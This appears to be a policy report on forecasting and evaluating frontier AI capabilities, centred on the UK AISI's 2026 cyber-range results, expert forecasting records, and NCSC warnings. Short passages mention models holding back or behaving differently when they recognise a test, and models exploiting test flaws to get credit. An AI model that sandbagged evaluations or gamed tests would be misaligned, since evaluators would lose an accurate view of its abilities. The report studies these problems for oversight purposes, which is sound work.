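Researchers should not look at the evaluation set until they have finished tuning, but this is hard to do for the tasks that matter most. If AISI reserved a quarter of its six longest cyber tasks for the final score, that score would depend on only one or two tasks. AISI would have to build many more long tasks or accept a very uncertain result.

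### Does a model with help show what the next one will do alone?

AISI believes elicitation could also be a way to forecast capabilities using few resources, since the next model may do alone what today's model can do only with help. AISI's figures fit this idea. One recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with a limit of 50 million. The best models have since reached about two hours at the 2.5 million limit, a horizon the weaker model could already exceed with more tokens. But AISI did not record this as a forecast, and the figures don't show how long the next model will take to match what today's model can do with help.

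van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, ran the closest thing to a direct test. They gave models different amounts of help on the same problems, for instance by showing them part of a worked solution. Small models that scored near zero alone began to succeed, and their scores rose smoothly as the help increased. The researchers then fitted one formula to all the results:

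accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's training compute or size, H is the amount of help, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The fit determines the other numbers. F, B and A limit how low or high the score can go. Because C and H are added together inside the curve, help can substitute for scale. For example, if β₂ is twice β₁, showing a model half of the solution has the same effect as training it with ten times the compute. To forecast a larger model's unaided score, the researchers entered its compute or size and set H to zero.

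One test used small models, with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute, to predict the target's score on school mathematics. A stronger model that had seen the solution helped the small models by influencing each token. The resulting forecast was within three percentage points of the target's actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

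This is good evidence that help can reveal an ability before a model shows it alone. But the main results leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, which is where the method could have raised a false alarm. The forecasts also stayed within families of similarly trained models. The tasks were mathematics and exam questions, and no published study appears to have tested the idea on frontier agents.

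AISI could try this method on its own cyber ranges by giving several generations of models the same graded hints and forecasting when a new model will need none. The method requires a worked solution, so it can't be used on undiscovered software flaws, but AISI already knows how to complete its ranges.

Giving a model repeated attempts is a simpler way to help it show its ability. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, a model's ordinary score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in its score afterwards. Success over many attempts was a much better predictor, roughly doubling the share of variation explained in the best cases. The ordinary score could even be misleading, because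 repeating the same worked solutions up to eight times in training raised it but led to worse performance after reinforcement learning.

How far to trust such a forecast depends on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, which is disputed. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training raised single-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered success over 256 attempts, suggesting that it added little new ability. However, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its predecessor by about 10% on programming problems, even when both had 1,024 attempts. Evaluators should therefore treat success over many attempts as a cautious forecast, since the next model may do better.

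### Models that do worse in tests

So far, the gap has come from testers who did not get the best out of a cooperative model. A model could also behave differently because something in the task suggests a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign of this and discuss how it might affect the result. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure such unexpressed awareness.

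*When does capability elicitation bound risk* separates two purposes of elicitation. Testers may want to know what a skilled person could get a model to do, or what the model might do by itself in situations the test did not include. They use similar techniques for both, including finetuning.

Finetuning is a useful check because it trains the model directly to succeed. Testers finetune the model on examples of good performance, then give it new tasks. If a few examples produce a large gain, the model probably had much of the ability already. If the score stays low after thorough training, the model more likely lacks the ability.

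Neither result is conclusive. A large gain could mean the model learned quickly during training, and it would not show whether the earlier low score came from a poor prompt or from the model holding back. A low score after training could mean the training was badly designed. The check also requires permission to train the model, which AISI often lacks.

### Scores that are too high

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. If its training data included the test questions, it may remember answers it could not work out. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this may have happened with newer models on FrontierMath, because some FrontierMath problems are public. Models also sometimes exploit a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the task. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private, cutting off internet access where the task does not need it,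 and checking transcripts for cheating.

Generous scoring can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer a model submitted, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, as often happened on HealthBench. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only nine when it did not.

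Whether it is fair to score a model on the best of several attempts depends on the task. It is reasonable for hacking, because a hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and try again. A patient who receives ten different pieces of medical advice may not know which is best.

AISI's cyber ranges are also easier than many real networks. The model starts with access to a small, weakly protected network that nobody is defending, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Test results may understate what the model can do on the range because of a token limit, and overstate what it could do to a defended target such as a bank because the range has no defenders. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Running the same models on AISI's planned defended ranges, with the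 defences on and off, would show how much the lack of defenders inflates the results.

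## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI capability been?

Officials who want to know what the next model will be able to do usually ask experts. Several groups have collected specific, dated forecasts from experts and others, and scored them. Most of these forecasts underestimated how well models would do on tests, though there are clear exceptions. Forecasts of what happens outside the tests have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

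### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks. The median forecasts for June 2022 were about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57% on MMLU, but the best models scored about 50% and 68%. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress on a third benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, was slower than the forecasters expected.

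A larger exercise followed between June and October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, as described in its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mainly about geopolitics. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

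| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result had a surprisal of 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. The four misses are not independent, because they all reflect the same general improvement in language models. The participants also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

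### A virology threshold crossed years early

The most worrying forecasting error for governments concerns biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would reach various abilities. One question used the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

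*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them in direct comparisons.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the people who built the test were also surprised to find that models had begun to overtake experts a year earlier. The forecasters were wrong partly because they didn't know how close existing models already were to the level they were forecasting. An earlier test would probably have helped them more than a better forecasting method.

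The median expert in the study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By the experts' estimates, then, a fivefold increase in risk had arrived at least five years earlier than they had forecast. They thought safeguards could undo most of such an increase. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

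These risk figures are much harder to check than forecasts of test scores. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks would not show whose risk estimate to trust.

### Novices who did worse than expected

Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when predicting the results of a laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected the forecasts before the results were in and reported them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In the trial, Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three core tasks needed to reconstruct a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Active Site randomly gave some novices only internet access and others the internet plus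 several language models from the summer of 2025, some of which lacked their usual biological safeguards.

| Group | Forecast with internet only | Forecast with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success on all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

*Forecasts are medians. The full sample also includes 30 biosecurity experts.*

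About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI. But even allowing for chance, the true success rate with AI was probably no higher than about 13%, half the median forecast. Virologists made the largest errors, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

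This trial and the virology test measured different things, so a forecaster could have been right about one and wrong about the other. Models could diagnose failed experiments better than most virologists, but novices using those models still struggled to do the experiments. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

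### A panel that keeps asking

Most surveys are one-off, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked for new forecasts roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

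Only a few of LEAP's predictions can be compared with events so far. One concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved one by 2025. Between August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of experts said 10% or less and another quarter said at least 50%. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

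About a year later, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several computer proof-checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

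A single event with a 10% chance is not very surprising (3.3 bits). Some forecasts were also low because of the prize rules, not because of doubts about AI's mathematical ability. The rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, and several panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. Others misjudged the technology, including one who wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all".

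The panel's forecast of time horizons was more clearly wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

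Extrapolating the recent trend would have been more accurate than the experts' median forecast. Before Mythos Preview, METR's 80% time horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about six hours by the end of December. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. The experts seem to have relied on that older, slower trend or assumed that the recent pace would not last.

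### Good on benchmarks, worse on the world

AI Digest's survey for 2025 produced the most accurate forecasts of benchmark scores. Its 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

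| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

*On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of human experts.*

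Two forecasts were almost exact and one was slightly too high. The largest error was again on hacking, which caused governments trouble in 2026. Epoch AI read the explanations some forecasters gave and found two likely reasons for the error. Some forecasters had called the benchmark hard without extending its past trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they may have misjudged the companies rather than the models.

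People who expected rapid progress were not always more accurate. A small group on the forecasting site Metaculus answered some of the same questions. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows that 15 people gave an estimate of 65.7% for FrontierMath, which was 25 points too high. In the larger survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

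Forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were less accurate. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was several months old. But even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

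Revenue forecasts have also been too high. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, which predicted very rapid progress. It finds that AI models reached the benchmark scores he described, but revenue fell well short of his figure of about $100 billion a year. The most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the weapons forecast as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so one such case is weak evidence of poor judgement. OpenAI also decides the ratings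 of its own models, and it can raise one as a precaution before anyone has shown that novices succeed in a laboratory.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a survey covering benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people do their work. Nobody can fully score the forecasts until the year ends.

### Do the errors run one way?

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks much more often than they have overestimated it, and nearly all of the largest errors have been underestimates. The gap between forecasts and results seems to have narrowed between 2022 and 2025, but the later survey attracted people who already expected rapid progress, so it is unclear how much the average expert had improved.

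The record so far, however, exaggerates how often experts predict AI abilities too late, because those errors show up sooner than the opposite ones. If an expert predicts that AI will reach some ability in 2035 and it does so in 2026, the error is clear immediately, but if AI takes until 2045, nobody will know the forecast was too early until 2035 has passed. The forecasts about the virology threshold and the mathematics prizes are both of this kind. Questions about a score on a fixed date are fairer because they can reveal errors in either direction at the same time.

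Repeated surveys provide separate evidence that forecasters have been too cautious. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that AI researchers in a large survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had expected in a similar survey a year before. Other forecasting methods have also moved towards earlier dates. A forecaster who uses all the available information should be as likely to move a date later as earlier. When the dates keep getting earlier, the previous forecasts probably gave too little weight to the evidence of fast progress.

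Some company leaders' forecasts have instead been too bold. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Murphy and colleagues cite his prediction alongside one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything. Neither man named a test that would settle whether his prediction had come true. The panel's experts gave a 23% chance to its "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, the one closest to what such leaders describe.

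### Experts, generalists and straight lines

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, but superforecasters came closer on the laboratory trial. Superforecasters generally expected less change, which made them less accurate when models improved quickly and more accurate when novices failed. The split may therefore not reflect skill at different kinds of questions. Across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

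Superforecasters may be changing how they forecast AI. By spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

Combining forecasts improves accuracy more reliably than selecting forecasters by profession. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It did not beat a formula that extended the existing trend, though the formula had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. This result alone provides little evidence about jumps in AI.

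Human and statistical forecasts can also be wrong in the same way. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, close to the high statistical estimates of 87% and 66% by Pimpale and colleagues. Both were too high on software and far too low on hacking. A government that used one to confirm the other would have been falsely reassured.

Asking a single expert is even riskier. Across the LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts. A minister who consults only one expert may hear a confident answer and miss about half of the uncertainty.

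### Writing the forecast down first

If a government institute recorded forecasts before running its tests, it could copy most of this with little effort. It could collect forecasts from outside experts and generalists as well as its own testers, set the scoring rules in advance, and calculate a simple trend forecast for comparison. LEAP's experts took a median of 44 minutes to complete each survey.

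Forecasts are hard to interpret when respondents misread the question. One LEAP question asked what panellists would say about AI progress in 2030, not how fast progress would be. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, respondents probably misread it, and the first report of the results treated the two as the same. LEAP changed the report's wording but maintained that its main findings held. Forecasts are also hard to score if the test they depend on can no longer settle the question. A comment on the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* describes an informal poll of METR staff about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. They gave an average chance of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, but only about 60% that the question would have a clear answer.

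Conditional forecasts, in which people say what they would believe if a particular result occurred, can show whether a test is worth running. METR (2025) used them to study when AI might greatly accelerate AI research. Experts and superforecasters agreed that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change their forecasts little, since many already expected models to saturate the benchmark by 2027. Success at month-long, open-ended research projects would change their forecasts more. An institute with limited staff could use such forecasts to decide which tests to build next.

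Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and that someone systematically check their predictions against events. They found that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration well. An institute that tests several frontier models a year and records perhaps a dozen forecasts for each could collect a useful number within two or three years.

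The Forecasting Research Institute publishes both forecasts and outcomes, as AI Digest and its partners do for their annual survey. METR has published outside forecasters' predictions, so an organisation that tests models can publish forecasts too. AISI publishes its cyber results without a dated forecast interval for each score, but it could start a public record by releasing more internal estimates like the one from February 2026.

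## Did testing foresee the cyber capability jumps of 2026?

Forecasters in 2025 underestimated models' hacking ability more than any other ability on AI Digest's list, and in 2026 AISI's testers underestimated it too. The testers knew that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks, and they were building harder tests to keep up. But between April and December, models completed three of AISI's cyber ranges for the first time, including one that AISI had meant to stay difficult for quite a while.

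### The spring results

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version AISI tested succeeded in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack. It succeeded in two of ten attempts, according to gentic.news.

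In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten. By then, AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones was three in ten.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would still produce a gap at least as large as three successes against six, in the newer version's favour, about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. AISI concluded that a notable capability jump doesn't always need a new release, since a later version of the same model can change the estimate. An institute that tested each named model only once would have recorded three successes in ten and missed the later result.

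Hacking puzzles alone would have suggested a different ranking. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level puzzles, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. Those scores put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead, but the newer Mythos Preview later completed the long attack twice as often.

Completing a range is an all-or-nothing result, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was. Epoch AI's estimate of about seven months ahead of trend is a more useful guide to its size. The jump was in exploiting software flaws, or turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI's June review left it unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding them. AISI's spring ranges couldn't settle this either, because AISI had planted a weak route in each one, so a model could succeed without discovering anything the designers didn't already know.

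### Five months to build, solved on first use

AISI removed the planted route from its next major test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy as its hardest range to date, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin, a technology journalist, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

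AISI tried three OpenAI models on it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human attackers to try the same range.

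Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X that the models had beaten the test the first time AISI ran it, and that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This is an unusually plain admission from the head of a testing body, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the error. But he wrote it after seeing the results, and he did not say how long AISI had expected the range to last, so the size of the error is unclear.

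GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate in this set-up is at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Thesis9 notes AISI's warning that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the difference in ability may be smaller than the difference in scores. Partial credit would help measure it, but is probably harder to award on a range with no planted route, because the designers cannot list the stages in advance.

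AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses about the network, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. The models had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted, and they did so in every completed run. This bears on the question that Epoch AI left open in June, but the Astra models are different models from Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't show that Epoch AI was wrong to be unsure.

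Zero Energy was saturated from its first day, at least for the Astra models, which differ on it only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was much better on both, with a median cost 61% lower. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, which is trivial for a government. Expert work is the scarce resource, and building the range took five months of it.

Those five months also help explain why the range didn't last. At the pace AISI had estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models could complete would double while the designers worked. To make a test last a year after completion, designers would have had to aim at models about a year and a half ahead of the ones they were studying. That is hard to do, because AISI had to judge the range's difficulty without any model that could solve it.

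### What the range left out

AISI ran all the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for early warning because officials need to know what the model can do if the protections fail. The public version of GPT-6 Astra is harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try many prompts, and anyone who obtained a version without safeguards would face no refusals.

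Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no security team monitoring and responding to intrusions. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. If those scores are a good guide, Astra improved much more at breaking in than at avoiding detection, and an alert security team would still have a reasonable chance of catching it.

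A misconfiguration made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials. They began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold inside. If all three models had this advantage, it cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. The result is also weaker evidence about the models' ability to break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

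Some other simplifications could have made the attack harder or easier. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI turned off internet access throughout, so the models could not look anything up. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models could do inside the range, since a better scaffold or a bigger budget might have helped them get further. But it would be misleading if applied to attacks on a well-defended company, where a security team could stop an attempt that succeeded in the simulation.

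Two competent tests of GPT-6 Astra, by Irregular and AISI, seemed to point to different answers on what mattered most to defenders, which was whether the model could break into well-defended targets. Irregular found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but not in "fully hardened" ones. In AISI's tests, Astra solved Zero Energy every time, although Zero Energy follows many good defensive practices. The two testers may have set different standards for a hardened target, and Irregular's models may not have started with a foothold. Still, an official who had read only Irregular's conclusion could reasonably have expected Zero Energy to hold.

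### What the NCSC told people to do

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. In its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report that quotes the post at length, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but not proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. It also expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only organisations that monitor for them.

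The NCSC advised organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, take offline old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and then strengthen everything else with better logins, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack. It said they should install security fixes on exposed systems within hours instead of days. It also warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that models anyone can download would probably reach similar cyber capability during 2027.

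Little of this advice was new, as the NCSC acknowledged, but that is one of its strengths as a response to surprise. An organisation that had followed it two years earlier would have been better protected against GPT-6.2 Astra, even if nobody had predicted the model. Precise forecasts matter more for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as when to replace a hospital's old computers or how many incident responders to train.

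The NCSC and its partners had been giving general warnings for months. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. On 21 September Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued that AI favoured attackers because defenders could not yet use it as freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted at the time that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the June warning, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

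Six weeks later, the position seemed much the same. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported on 3 November that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, saw a "real prospect" of such a rise, but that experts had still not observed an increase in exploitation to match the many newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also forecast that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

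On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So the rise that Horne described as a prospect at the start of November had probably already begun. Victims need time to investigate and report an attack, and to work out whether AI was involved, so the count of attacks lagged behind events by weeks or even a couple of months, and a government that waits for that count before acting will always start late.

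The NCSC attributed the rise to attackers using frameworks originally written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and their tools gave them only abilities that a typical attacker could already have obtained. The increase therefore seems to have come mostly from more people using existing abilities, so AISI could have tested every new frontier model perfectly and still not predicted it.

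### How much notice did the tests give?

For each model, the useful comparison is between the date people could use it and the date someone learned from AISI what it could do.

| Model (all 2026) | Release | AISI's range tests | AISI's report | Official advice or warning around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected organisations | Before release | April; newer version in May | NCSC advice on finding flaws with AI, by May |
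| GPT-5.5 | By May | By May | By May | Five Eyes alert, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Date unclear | 1 December | NCSC warning, 21 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unveiled 3 September | Date unclear | 1 December | NCSC warning, 21 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 17 November | 10–13 November | 1 December | NCSC posts, 24 November and 1 December |

Testing worked best in April, when AISI published its findings from a pre-release examination of Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting access to selected organisations. Defenders could read about the model's cyber ability before most attackers could use the model. This advantage was brief, because by May AISI had found that a rival's model could sometimes complete the same cyber range.

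Testing gave much less warning of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on the 17th. If AISI passed on its findings the day it finished, ministers had four days' warning. Everyone else learned of the result two weeks after the release. Four days is enough to warn the operators of a few critical networks, but most organisations could not even decide which systems to take offline in that time.

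For GPT-6 Astra, the answer depends on when AISI finished building Zero Energy, which is unclear. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reports that OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September but delayed public access because of its cyber abilities. AISI says it built its harder ranges after its April report. Five months of work would therefore have ended in September at the earliest, so the range was probably not ready when OpenAI unveiled Astra. The pause in AISI's riskiest cyber tests may have caused further delay. By holding back public access, OpenAI may have given AISI time to test Astra before the public could use it, but the known dates are not enough to confirm this. AISI's public report came 89 days after the unveiling.

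OpenAI publicly warned that Astra might be dangerous at least three months before AISI published anything about the model's performance on Zero Energy. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

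A company that says it cannot rule something out is making a weak claim, since it could say so about many models that turn out to be harmless, but later evidence supported the claim in this case. OpenAI went on to rate both Astra models Critical, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. This suggests that the developer, which can test a model throughout training, was better able to anticipate the jump than AISI, a government body that received the model near the end. AISI contributed a result from an organization with no stake in selling the model.

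### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

AISI foresaw that cyber capabilities would keep improving quickly. In May it warned that, at the current pace, British organisations would have to deal with tangible risks "in the coming months". The timescale the Five Eyes gave in June was roughly right, because AI-assisted attacks were increasing by September, though the attackers mostly used older tools. A minister who asked in the spring whether to prepare for much better AI hackers by the end of the year would have been correctly told to do so.

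Neither AISI nor its partners foresaw the size of the jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond AISI's trend, and Zero Energy was too easy for the Astra models. AISI still can't say how large the later jump was, because it has no precise measure of how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. If it had estimated how long a human expert would need for Zero Energy, as it did for The Last Ones, outsiders could roughly compare the later jump with the trend.

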